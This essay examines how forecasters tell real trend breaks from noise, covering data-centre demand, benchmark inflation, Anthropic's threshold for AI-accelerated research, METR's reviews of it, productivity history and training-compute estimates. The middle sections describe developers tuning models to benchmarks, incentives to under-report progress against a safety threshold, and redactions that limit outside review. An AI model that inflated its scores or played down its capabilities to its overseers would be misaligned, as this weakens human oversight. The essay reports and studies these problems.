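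According to the laboratory's December 2024 report, consumption then rose from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023, or about 18% a year. The 2023 figure was 4.4% of US electricity. In 2016 the laboratory had projected about 73 TWh for 2020, so forecasters who had rightly rejected the claims of 1999 could still miss the real break. The 2024 report projected between 325 and 580 TWh for 2028.

Those consumption figures are estimates of what equipment actually used. Many of today's load forecasts depend instead on how much power developers request, and developers have good reason to request too much. A company that wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre may apply to four utilities and build where it can get power first. If each utility counts the project in full, their forecasts add up to 2,000 megawatts. Duplicate applications can also make demand appear to accelerate when it hasn't. A shortage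 of grid connections encourages developers to apply to more utilities, and if they go from two applications per project to four, requests double even if they plan no more data centres.

Utilities have their own reasons not to be too sceptical about future demand, since regulators usually let them earn a return on the power lines and plants they build, and customers blame them for blackouts. By late 2025, large electricity users, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 200 GW to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was about 85 GW. That November, the consultancy Grid Strategies added up the forecasts of utilities and grid operators across the country, which implied that US peak demand would rise by 166 GW in five years, roughly 90 GW of it from data centres. Grid Strategies judged the data-centre part about 25 GW too high, because analysts who study the industry expected less.

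Even the lower number would be a huge increase. Duplicate applications are a reason to lower the forecasts, but they cannot explain why estimated consumption had already more than doubled by 2023.

### Training for the test

AI developers have a similar influence over benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to track progress. They know which scores customers and investors will look at, and they can train their models on tasks like those in the tests. Test questions may also end up in the training data by accident.

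Suppose that real improvement raises the score on a benchmark by 10 points a year. In year 3, developers begin to train for the benchmark, which adds 6 extra points that year, 3 the next and 1 the year after. The measured gains in years 1 to 6 are 10, 10, 16, 13, 11 and 10 points. An observer in year 3 would suspect an acceleration, but the score ends up 10 points above its old trend and growing at the same rate as before. If developers target a new benchmark every year, an index that combines many benchmarks can overstate the rate of real improvement for much longer. Targeting can also hide a real slowdown if developers do more of it when other progress is harder to make.

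Some of the extra points may reflect a real improvement, since training on thousands of programming problems may make a model better at programming in general. The bias is the part of the gain that disappears on new problems of the same kind.

Developers can raise a score without further training by choosing which version to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would, on average, be about two standard deviations above the mean.

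Comparisons between companies are also harder because some tune their models to benchmarks more than others. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration is smaller for all developers' models than for those of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the second is right, competitors' scores may have made the earlier frontier look more advanced than it was, and the later rise look smaller.

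Companies also decide which models outsiders can measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress across Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when its unreleased models are included.

### A safety threshold tied to the rate of progress

Anthropic's safety policy gives it a further reason to care how fast its progress appears to be, because the policy sets a threshold for the point at which AI greatly accelerates the company's own research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to reach the threshold is to double the pace, making two years of normal progress in one. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. By the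 time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security, records of all critical development work and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. These are expensive, so the company has a motive to find that it is still below the threshold. This doesn't show that anyone changed an estimate, but it makes the method of estimation important.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate AI research. The usual tests no longer gave much support for this claim. The model had completed most of one internal set of research tasks about as well as the scoring allowed. On another set it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's 0.6 threshold for ruling out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic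 also tracked the pace of improvement, which it thought, with low confidence, had been relatively steady for about a year.

That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

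METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. The introduction told staff that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its trials with software developers.

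Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five for clarification and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR objected to this in its original review, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

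Anthropic had an understandable reason to contact people whose answers seemed to rest on a misunderstanding, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, so the procedure could remove false alarms and would miss anyone who had wrongly chosen "unlikely".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. It also objected that Anthropic had mainly ruled out *full* automation, even though AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

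Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. A revised threshold can be an improvement, but it also makes two reports harder to compare, as a new set of test tasks does. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the August report acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

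METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two", which was true but would have been equally true of an acceleration of 1.2. If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the real figure exceeds two is almost one in two. A yes-or-no threshold encourages a company to report only which side of the line its best estimate falls on, not how close it is.

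In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic called a doubling a "potential early warning" and said the danger it has in mind is a much more extreme acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *Anthropic Risk Report* and credits the company with disclosing a lot that it could have kept to itself. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

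The company's position changed in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus had first warned investors that it might not identify an acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened in the past. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A prospectus creates different incentives from a safety report, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. It is also possible that the evidence had simply become stronger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had concluded four days earlier, from METR's published findings, that Anthropic was already over the line. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.)

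### Checks that reduce the bias

One remedy is to make developers pay for exaggerated requests. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved new terms for large data centres that connect to the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, developers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, though the new terms may have made some real ones unprofitable. Texas passed a law the same year requiring developers to disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state, which should expose some duplicates, but not applications in other states.

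Researchers can check whether developers have targeted a benchmark by writing new questions and keeping them secret. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, writing about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. The comparison can therefore help show which scores were inflated by targeting and which were not. The new questions must stay secret, but developers may see them when an outsider runs the test on their servers.

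Audits help with figures that outsiders cannot measure. The Saudi state oil company paid the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton to audit its reserves before selling shares in 2019. The auditors estimated about 263 billion barrels, slightly more than the company's own figure. The audit makes it hard to dismiss the Saudi total as an invention, but it cannot show that the 1990 jump was justified when the country reported it, because the audit came three decades later and drew on newer technology.

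METR's access to Anthropic has become much deeper. For the February report, METR worked from the text itself, a private supplement and written answers to its questions. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. They also learned when most employees first got access to particular models, so they could date progress inside the company without waiting for public releases.

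METR's independence has limits. It takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it needs the company's permission to see the evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also veto METR's review of the February report and an October review of a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

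METR controlled the conclusions of its eleven-week investigation, but Anthropic could remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

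## How well do people judge that a trend has changed?

Even with accurate figures, a forecaster has to decide whether a surprising one is noise or a change in the trend. Psychologists have studied how well people do this by giving them series of numbers. Because the experimenters control both the noise and the breaks, they can calculate the right answer and compare it with people's judgments.

### Experiments with hidden changes

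In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) had 40 people at the University of Chicago watch a computer draw coloured balls from an urn. Each series began with an urn of mostly red balls, but the computer could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones before any of the ten draws. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers.

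The experiment varied how much the urns differed, from a 60/40 mix of colours to 90/10, and how likely a switch was before each draw, from 2% to 20%. Participants could see both numbers on screen throughout.

How strongly a blue ball suggests a switch depends on these numbers. With 60/40 urns and a 2% chance of a switch, the odds of a switch before the first draw are 2 to 98. A blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the red one, so drawing one raises the odds to 3 to 98, a probability of about 3%. Even three blue balls in a row raise it only to 13%. With 90/10 urns and a 20% chance of a switch, the odds start at 20 to 80 and a blue ball is nine times as likely after a switch, so one raises the probability to 69%. Someone who answers 30% in both cases gives ten times the correct probability in the stable, noisy setting and less than half of it in the unstable, clear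 one.

Massey and Wu call this pattern "system neglect". People react mainly to the latest signal and give too little weight to how noisy the signals are or how often the system changes. Massey and Wu suggest this happens because the signal is in the foreground, while the system's properties are in the background.

Participants took the settings into account, but not enough. The model that best fitted their answers implies that they treated a ball that was 1.5 times as likely after a switch as if it were about twice as likely, and one that was nine times as likely as if it were five to six times as likely. They still underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the most unstable and clear setting, a blue ball typically raised their estimate by 12 percentage points instead of 23. In the most stable and noisy setting, it raised the estimate by 2 points instead of 6. The shortfall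 in points was larger in the unstable setting, as system neglect predicts, but it was smaller as a share of the correct change.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls so that the right answer was nearly the same in different settings. For example, the chance of a switch was 41% after three reds followed by three blues in a stable, noisy setting, and almost the same after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, clear setting. People tended to overestimate the chance in the stable, noisy settings and underestimate it in the unstable, clear ones.

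In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, and they should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. They first did so when the chance of a switch was on average only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but 90% in the most unstable and clear one. The 11% may exaggerate how readily people see a change, since 40% of the balls in the red urn are blue and someone might occasionally predict blue for that reason alone. But the first two experiments avoid that problem and show the same pattern.

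In the first experiment, participants learned after each series whether and when the switch had happened. Practice helped a little at the start, but system neglect persisted to the end. The same model also fitted the over- and underreactions of 30 people in a later study of the task, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*.

### Forecasting a noisy series

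Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found system neglect in a task closer to ordinary forecasting. Participants saw a product's past demand and predicted the next figure. Each figure combined a temporary shock, which affected only that period, with a permanent shock, which moved all later demand too. A simple way to update a forecast is to move it by a share *α* of the latest error:

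$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \alpha\,(D_t - F_t)$$

Here *F* is the forecast and *D* is actual demand. If *c* is the standard deviation of the permanent shocks and *n* that of the temporary ones, the best share is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/W}}, \qquad W = \frac{c^2}{n^2}$$

When there were no permanent shocks, every error was noise, so the best response was to leave the forecast unchanged. Participants nevertheless moved their forecasts by 39% of the latest error. When the permanent shocks were four times as large as the temporary ones, the best response was to move the forecast by 94% of the latest error, but participants moved theirs by only 70%.

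The finding has held up well. *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the two conditions with 274 students at two universities. The shares were 37% and 29% in the stable condition, and 79% at both universities in the unstable one. These are somewhat closer to the best values than the original shares were, but the errors go in the same directions.

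Kremer and colleagues also found that these biases reduced accuracy more in stable settings, which the updating rule explains. A forecaster who always adjusted the forecast by 39% of the error in the stable series would have an average squared error about 24% larger than necessary. Adjusting by 70% in the unstable series would make it only about 7% larger than necessary, because the forecast soon catches up with most of each change.

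These results suggest that people watching a steady but noisy technology trend tend to announce too many breaks. When a technology is changing fast and the evidence is clear, they may adjust too little. But most participants were students, who spent an hour or so on a series that meant nothing to them. Professional forecasters know more about their subject, though nobody tells them how noisy their data are or how often the trend breaks.

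### Greenspan and the missing productivity growth

The acceleration of American productivity in the 1990s was a natural test of how well economists recognise a change in trend. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, had grown by about 1.5% a year since 1973. Economists now estimate that growth returned to almost 3% a year around 1996 or 1997.

In September 1996, several members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee wanted to raise rates because unemployment was low and they expected inflation to rise. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, argued that productivity was growing faster than the official figures indicated. Companies were reporting healthy profits while pay rose and prices stayed fairly stable. If *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth of output per hour, *g*<sub>W</sub> that of hourly pay, *g*<sub>P</sub> that of prices and *g*<sub>M</sub> that of the margin between prices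 and labour costs, then

$$g_A = g_W - g_P + g_M$$

For instance, if pay grows by 3.5%, prices by 2% and the margin by 0.5%, output per hour must be growing by 2%. If official statistics overestimate price increases, they underestimate how much companies produce and can miss this growth.

Greenspan asked the Federal Reserve's staff to break the official data down by industry. Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman found that the data implied productivity had fallen for many years in some service industries, which was hard to believe because companies in those industries were profitable and buying computers. The committee left interest rates unchanged until March 1997, and inflation stayed low.

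Later revisions brought the official figures much closer to Greenspan's view. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the figures available to economists at the time. The table compares the published growth rate for 1996 with contemporary estimates of the long-run trend from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. All figures are in per cent a year.

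| Early in | Official productivity growth for 1996 | CBO's estimate of the trend | Survey's estimate of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

A break test in early 1997 would have found no acceleration, because measured growth had been below its old average for two years. Greenspan's doubts about the data were more useful than any analysis of them. But the later revisions don't confirm every part of his argument. Growth in 1995 stayed weak, at 1% or less in every later version of the figures. Some of the upward revision in late 1999 came from a change in how statisticians measured output. That change slightly reduced the measured acceleration, because it raised average growth by 0.4 percentage points in 1987–1994 and by only 0.2 in 1995–1998.

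Formal tests found evidence of the acceleration only years later. In 2001, Hansen tested productivity in durable goods manufacturing and found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996. This could not settle the wider argument, because durable goods include computers. The economist Robert Gordon had argued that about half of the overall acceleration was a temporary effect of the business cycle and that much of the rest was confined to information technology. Even with data up to 2003, a test by Edge and colleagues for a single break in productivity outside farming gave a p-value of about 10%, too high to meet the usual standard. This may be partly because a test for one break is poorly suited to a series that slowed in 1973 and sped up again in the 1990s.

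### Why did economists take so long?

The survey's estimate of the trend barely moved until 1999 and then jumped in a single year. Edge and colleagues found that this pattern is closely reproduced by a simple rule that moves the estimated trend each year by 11.5% of the difference between the latest growth rate and the previous estimate. They calculated this share with the formula for the best share in the demand experiment, using growth in place of demand. It implies that the typical yearly shock to the trend is only about an eighth as large as the temporary noise.

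Such a cautious rule adjusts so slowly that five years after a permanent change in trend growth, the estimate reflects less than half of it. The rule puts trend growth in early 1999 at 1.4% using the data available then, and at only 1.8% using the data available in 2004. Economists were slow to recognise the change partly because the early data were wrong, and partly because even good data would have justified only a gradual revision of their estimates.

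The professionals therefore did not overreact to noise as the students did in the stable demand series. It is harder to say whether they underreacted, because estimates of the best share are very uncertain. One study from the period put it at 22%, which would make an economist who moved by 11.5% too cautious. But the 22% rule produced a more volatile trend, which fell further in the mid-1990s than the survey's estimate did.

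They had learned just as gradually when productivity slowed in the 1970s. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It didn't cut the figure to 1.5% until 1979, six years after the usual date for the break.

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to detect changes in productivity growth sooner by using more than productivity data. Growth theory implies that, over long periods, pay and consumer spending per hour of work should grow at the same rate as productivity. In *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003), they fed all three series into the model of high and low growth described earlier. Productivity data alone could not establish that growth had shifted in the 1990s. With the other two series added, and data up to early 1999, the model put the probability of high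 growth above 90%.

That test used revised data. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, by Kahn and Rich, repeated it in 2006 using only the data that had been available each August. The model's estimated probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 the estimates were almost the same as those made with hindsight. The survey's big jump came in early 2000, so the model would have detected the change about half a year earlier. But adding share prices to the model made its estimates more erratic.

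The model's designers knew about the break when they chose its variables, an advantage no forecaster had in 1998, so they could only test the model fairly on the next break.

### The slowdown of the mid-2000s

The trend soon returned to slow growth, a break that Kahn and Rich now date to 2004 or 2005. The survey's estimate of the trend happened to reach its highest value in ten years, 2.6%, in early 2004.

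In late 2005, weak pay growth raised the model's estimate of the probability that slow growth had returned. Official revisions then raised the pay figures, and the signal disappeared. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called it a "false alarm" and put the probability of slow growth below 5%. In hindsight, the alarm was correct and the revised data were misleading.

*The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) describes what happened next. In mid-2007, another revision lowered estimated growth over the previous three years, and within two months the model gave a high probability that slow growth had begun in 2004. In 2009, productivity appeared to grow by more than 6% during the recovery from the recession, and the model's probability of slow growth began to fall. In June 2011, it was still only about 40%. Another downward revision raised it to 90% in August, seven years after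 the slowdown began.

The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) says that the model detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. That is fair for its first strong signal, but in 2006 the model would still have indicated high growth, and in early 2011 its results would have been unclear. Detecting a break once is less useful if the next revision can reverse the conclusion.

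### The same argument over AI

American productivity growth has picked up again, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimated that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). He sees this as the start of a "harvest phase". When companies adopt a new technology, their staff spend time on training and new ways of working, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and improves when those investments pay off, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson added that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

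Statistical models give less certain answers. Cleveland Fed researchers put the probability of high growth at 41% using the November 2024 data. Three months earlier, their model had pointed to low growth. The change came largely from a revision that raised estimates of productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and of pay growth by 0.35. A related model in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability at 57% for the end of 2025 if it uses labour productivity, but only 21% if it uses total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment and other resources that workers have.

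The San Francisco researchers take some encouragement from the 1990s. When they ran the model with data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity gave the stronger signal, as it does today. This shows that a boom can begin with mixed signals, but not how often mixed signals appear without a boom following. Kahn and Rich found that several times after 1973 their model raised the probability of high growth during a recovery, but the improvement did not last.

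Philip Luck makes the sceptical case in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Output has been growing at about its old pace, while growth in hours worked has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year. Luck thinks companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back or, up to 2024, which became more productive.

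The industry evidence is a better test than the national total because it can distinguish between two explanations that predict the same total. It makes AI an unlikely cause of the gains before 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2025 itself, because Luck had no detailed industry figures for that year. Comparing today with the 1990s also means comparing early figures with ones that statisticians have revised for decades, and the 1990s boom was not apparent in early 1997 either.

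In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included an allowance for AI in its productivity forecast for the first time. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, if productivity growth differs from the forecast by 0.1 percentage points a year, federal borrowing changes by about $300 billion over ten years. If the whole productivity gain from slower growth in hours worked proved temporary, borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected.

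### How have forecasters of AI done?

Forecasters of AI have mostly underestimated its progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, exchanged arguments and made predictions on many subjects, including how soon AI would reach certain test scores.

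In 2025, the institute checked the predictions whose outcomes were known by then. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
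| Gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal score was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

The experts did better, but the four questions are weaker evidence of this than they seem. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But a single surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, drove all four results, so someone slightly more optimistic about those models would have scored better on every question. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

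The participants expected much faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable power and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Always raising forecasts of new technology would have improved their AI predictions but made the hydrogen and carbon removal predictions worse.

Another of the institute's studies found that experts can also miss a change that is about to happen. Around the start of 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030. Tests with the biosecurity group SecureBio showed that an OpenAI model had reached that level by April 2025. Although the experts understood virology, they had apparently not kept up with AI models.

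The institute has since set up a standing panel of several hundred experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours and use 7% of US electricity in 2030. The accuracy of these forecasts won't be known until then.

Some AI specialists also expected little acceleration in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If AI accounted for just over half of that doubling, it sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.4 or 1.5, depending on how one divides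 the total, which is above Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt's miss is less clear once METR's uncertainty is taken into account. METR's interval for the overall acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3. At the lower end, half of the acceleration would be about 1.15, which is within Greenblatt's range. But several specialists were surprised in the same direction, and Mowshowitz, who had expected a larger speedup, argues that they should ask what was wrong with their earlier estimates.

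These errors look like the underreaction that people show in unstable settings with clear signals. The tournament participants made their forecasts when language models were already improving quickly, and many probably gave too much weight to the slower progress of earlier years. The experiments cannot establish that this caused the errors, because nobody knows what a forecaster should have predicted in 2022.

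### When does knowing the mechanism help?

An expert who understands what drives a trend can sometimes recognise a break before any statistical test on the series detects it. Greenspan did so because his explanation could be checked against other figures. If productivity was really rising, profits, pay and prices had to fit together in a certain way. The Federal Reserve's staff could also look for the specific fault he suspected in the data. Waiting for more of the same official figures would have been a poor way to find out whether he was right.

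Knowing the mechanism helps much less if the expert doesn't know how strong it is or how soon it will act. Computer enthusiasts in the 1970s were right that computers would make workers more productive, but Cleveland Fed researchers point out that the information technology revolution began during a productivity slowdown that lasted more than 20 years. James Hamilton was also right in 2013 that shale wells decline quickly, but he couldn't tell from that how much oil would come from drilling more of them.

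Supporters of the J-curve can attribute weak productivity to the investment phase and strong productivity to the harvest, so neither result tests the idea unless they say in advance which industries should improve and when. They could predict, for example, that industries that invested heavily in AI and retraining will gain more than industries that only had surplus workers. Luck's comparison up to 2024 counts against an early harvest. The same comparison for 2025 and 2026 would be a fairer test of Brynjolfsson's claim.

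A correct call can also be luck. Kahn and Rich estimated that a period of low productivity growth lasts about 18 years on average, a rough figure because the data contain so few such periods. Suppose that one commentator in ten has real insight and names the right year for an acceleration 80% of the time. The other nine guess, each announcing an acceleration at random about once every 18 years. After one correct call, the chance that the commentator has insight rises from 10% to about 61%. But if the guessers announce an acceleration every other year, the same correct call raises it only to 15%.

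The commentator's earlier false alarms therefore matter as much as the success. A second correct call would be strong evidence of insight, but that could take decades because these breaks are so rare. Until then, the best evidence is whether the same explanation correctly predicts smaller things, such as next year's profits or which industries will improve first.

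## Has the growth of AI computing power broken its trend?

AI forecasters rely heavily on computing power because it is the easiest input to AI progress to measure. Since 2018 they have announced several breaks in its growth trend. Some depended on which models the analyst counted. Others came from tracking a single series, such as the size of the largest training run, while companies were using their chips for other purposes.

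### How researchers estimate training compute

Few AI companies publish the training compute of their models, so researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. The first is to count operations. A language model performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of a word, that it processes. Training takes another four to work out how each parameter should change. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

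$$C \approx 6ND$$

The second way starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to compare the two. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. At their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed 10²⁵ operations in that time, which puts utilisation at about a third. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' peak speed. An estimate from the chip-hours alone, assuming 40% utilisation at the higher speed, would have been 8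 × 10²⁴, more than double the first formula's result.

When a company reveals almost nothing about a model, researchers can infer its compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, with 90% error ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The estimate for GPT-4 is in the grade with the widest range. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about 8 months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals more than two years. These errors largely average out over a decade, but they can easily hide a real break in the last few models or create a false one.

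### The 3.4-month doubling of 2018

"AI and Compute", published by OpenAI in May 2018, compared well-known AI systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, after doubling about every two years from 1959. Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough for a rise of that size.

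OpenAI attributed the rise mainly to researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years and warned against being confident that it would stop soon. But it also said that past trends could not show how long growth would continue.

OpenAI's own figures implied a limit to this growth. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. Even if chips gave 40% more computing per dollar each year, the hardware for the largest run would have to cost about eight times as much each year. Starting from $5 million, that cost would reach $1 trillion in about six years. OpenAI nevertheless thought that absolute limits "remain far away".

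Growth slowed almost at once. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Extended to March 2023, the line overestimates the compute of GPT-4 by a factor of roughly 160.

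The slowdown was hard to confirm while it was happening. In the comments below the post, a reader pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations for AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. Lyzhov had calculated 2 × 10²³. The two figures differed partly because they were based on different readings of DeepMind's description of the training. Another reader then noticed that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest estimate was 40 times the lowest, so a forecaster's view of the whole trend could depend on how they interpreted the description of one system's training.

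### How the choice of models changes the trend

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They also separated a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used roughly 100 times as much compute as the others. Within this group, compute doubled only about every 10 months.

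The earlier break is convincing because the doubling time changed more than threefold, and moving the breakpoint from 2010 to 2012 barely affected the result. The separate class of large models is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked its members by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar growth rates, but this doesn't show that the class was real, because any threshold splits the data into larger and smaller models.

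The table shows how much the result depends on the period and the models.

| Period | Models | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | All 31 | 3.7 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | All 62 | 4.5 |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | All 93 | 5.7 |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | 7 large models | 3.0 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 15 large models | 8.7 |

In the first three rows, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the two shorter trend lines do not meet. The first line ends in December 2017 at about 10²¹ operations, while the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. An analyst who compared only the two slopes would report a slight slowdown and miss this drop.

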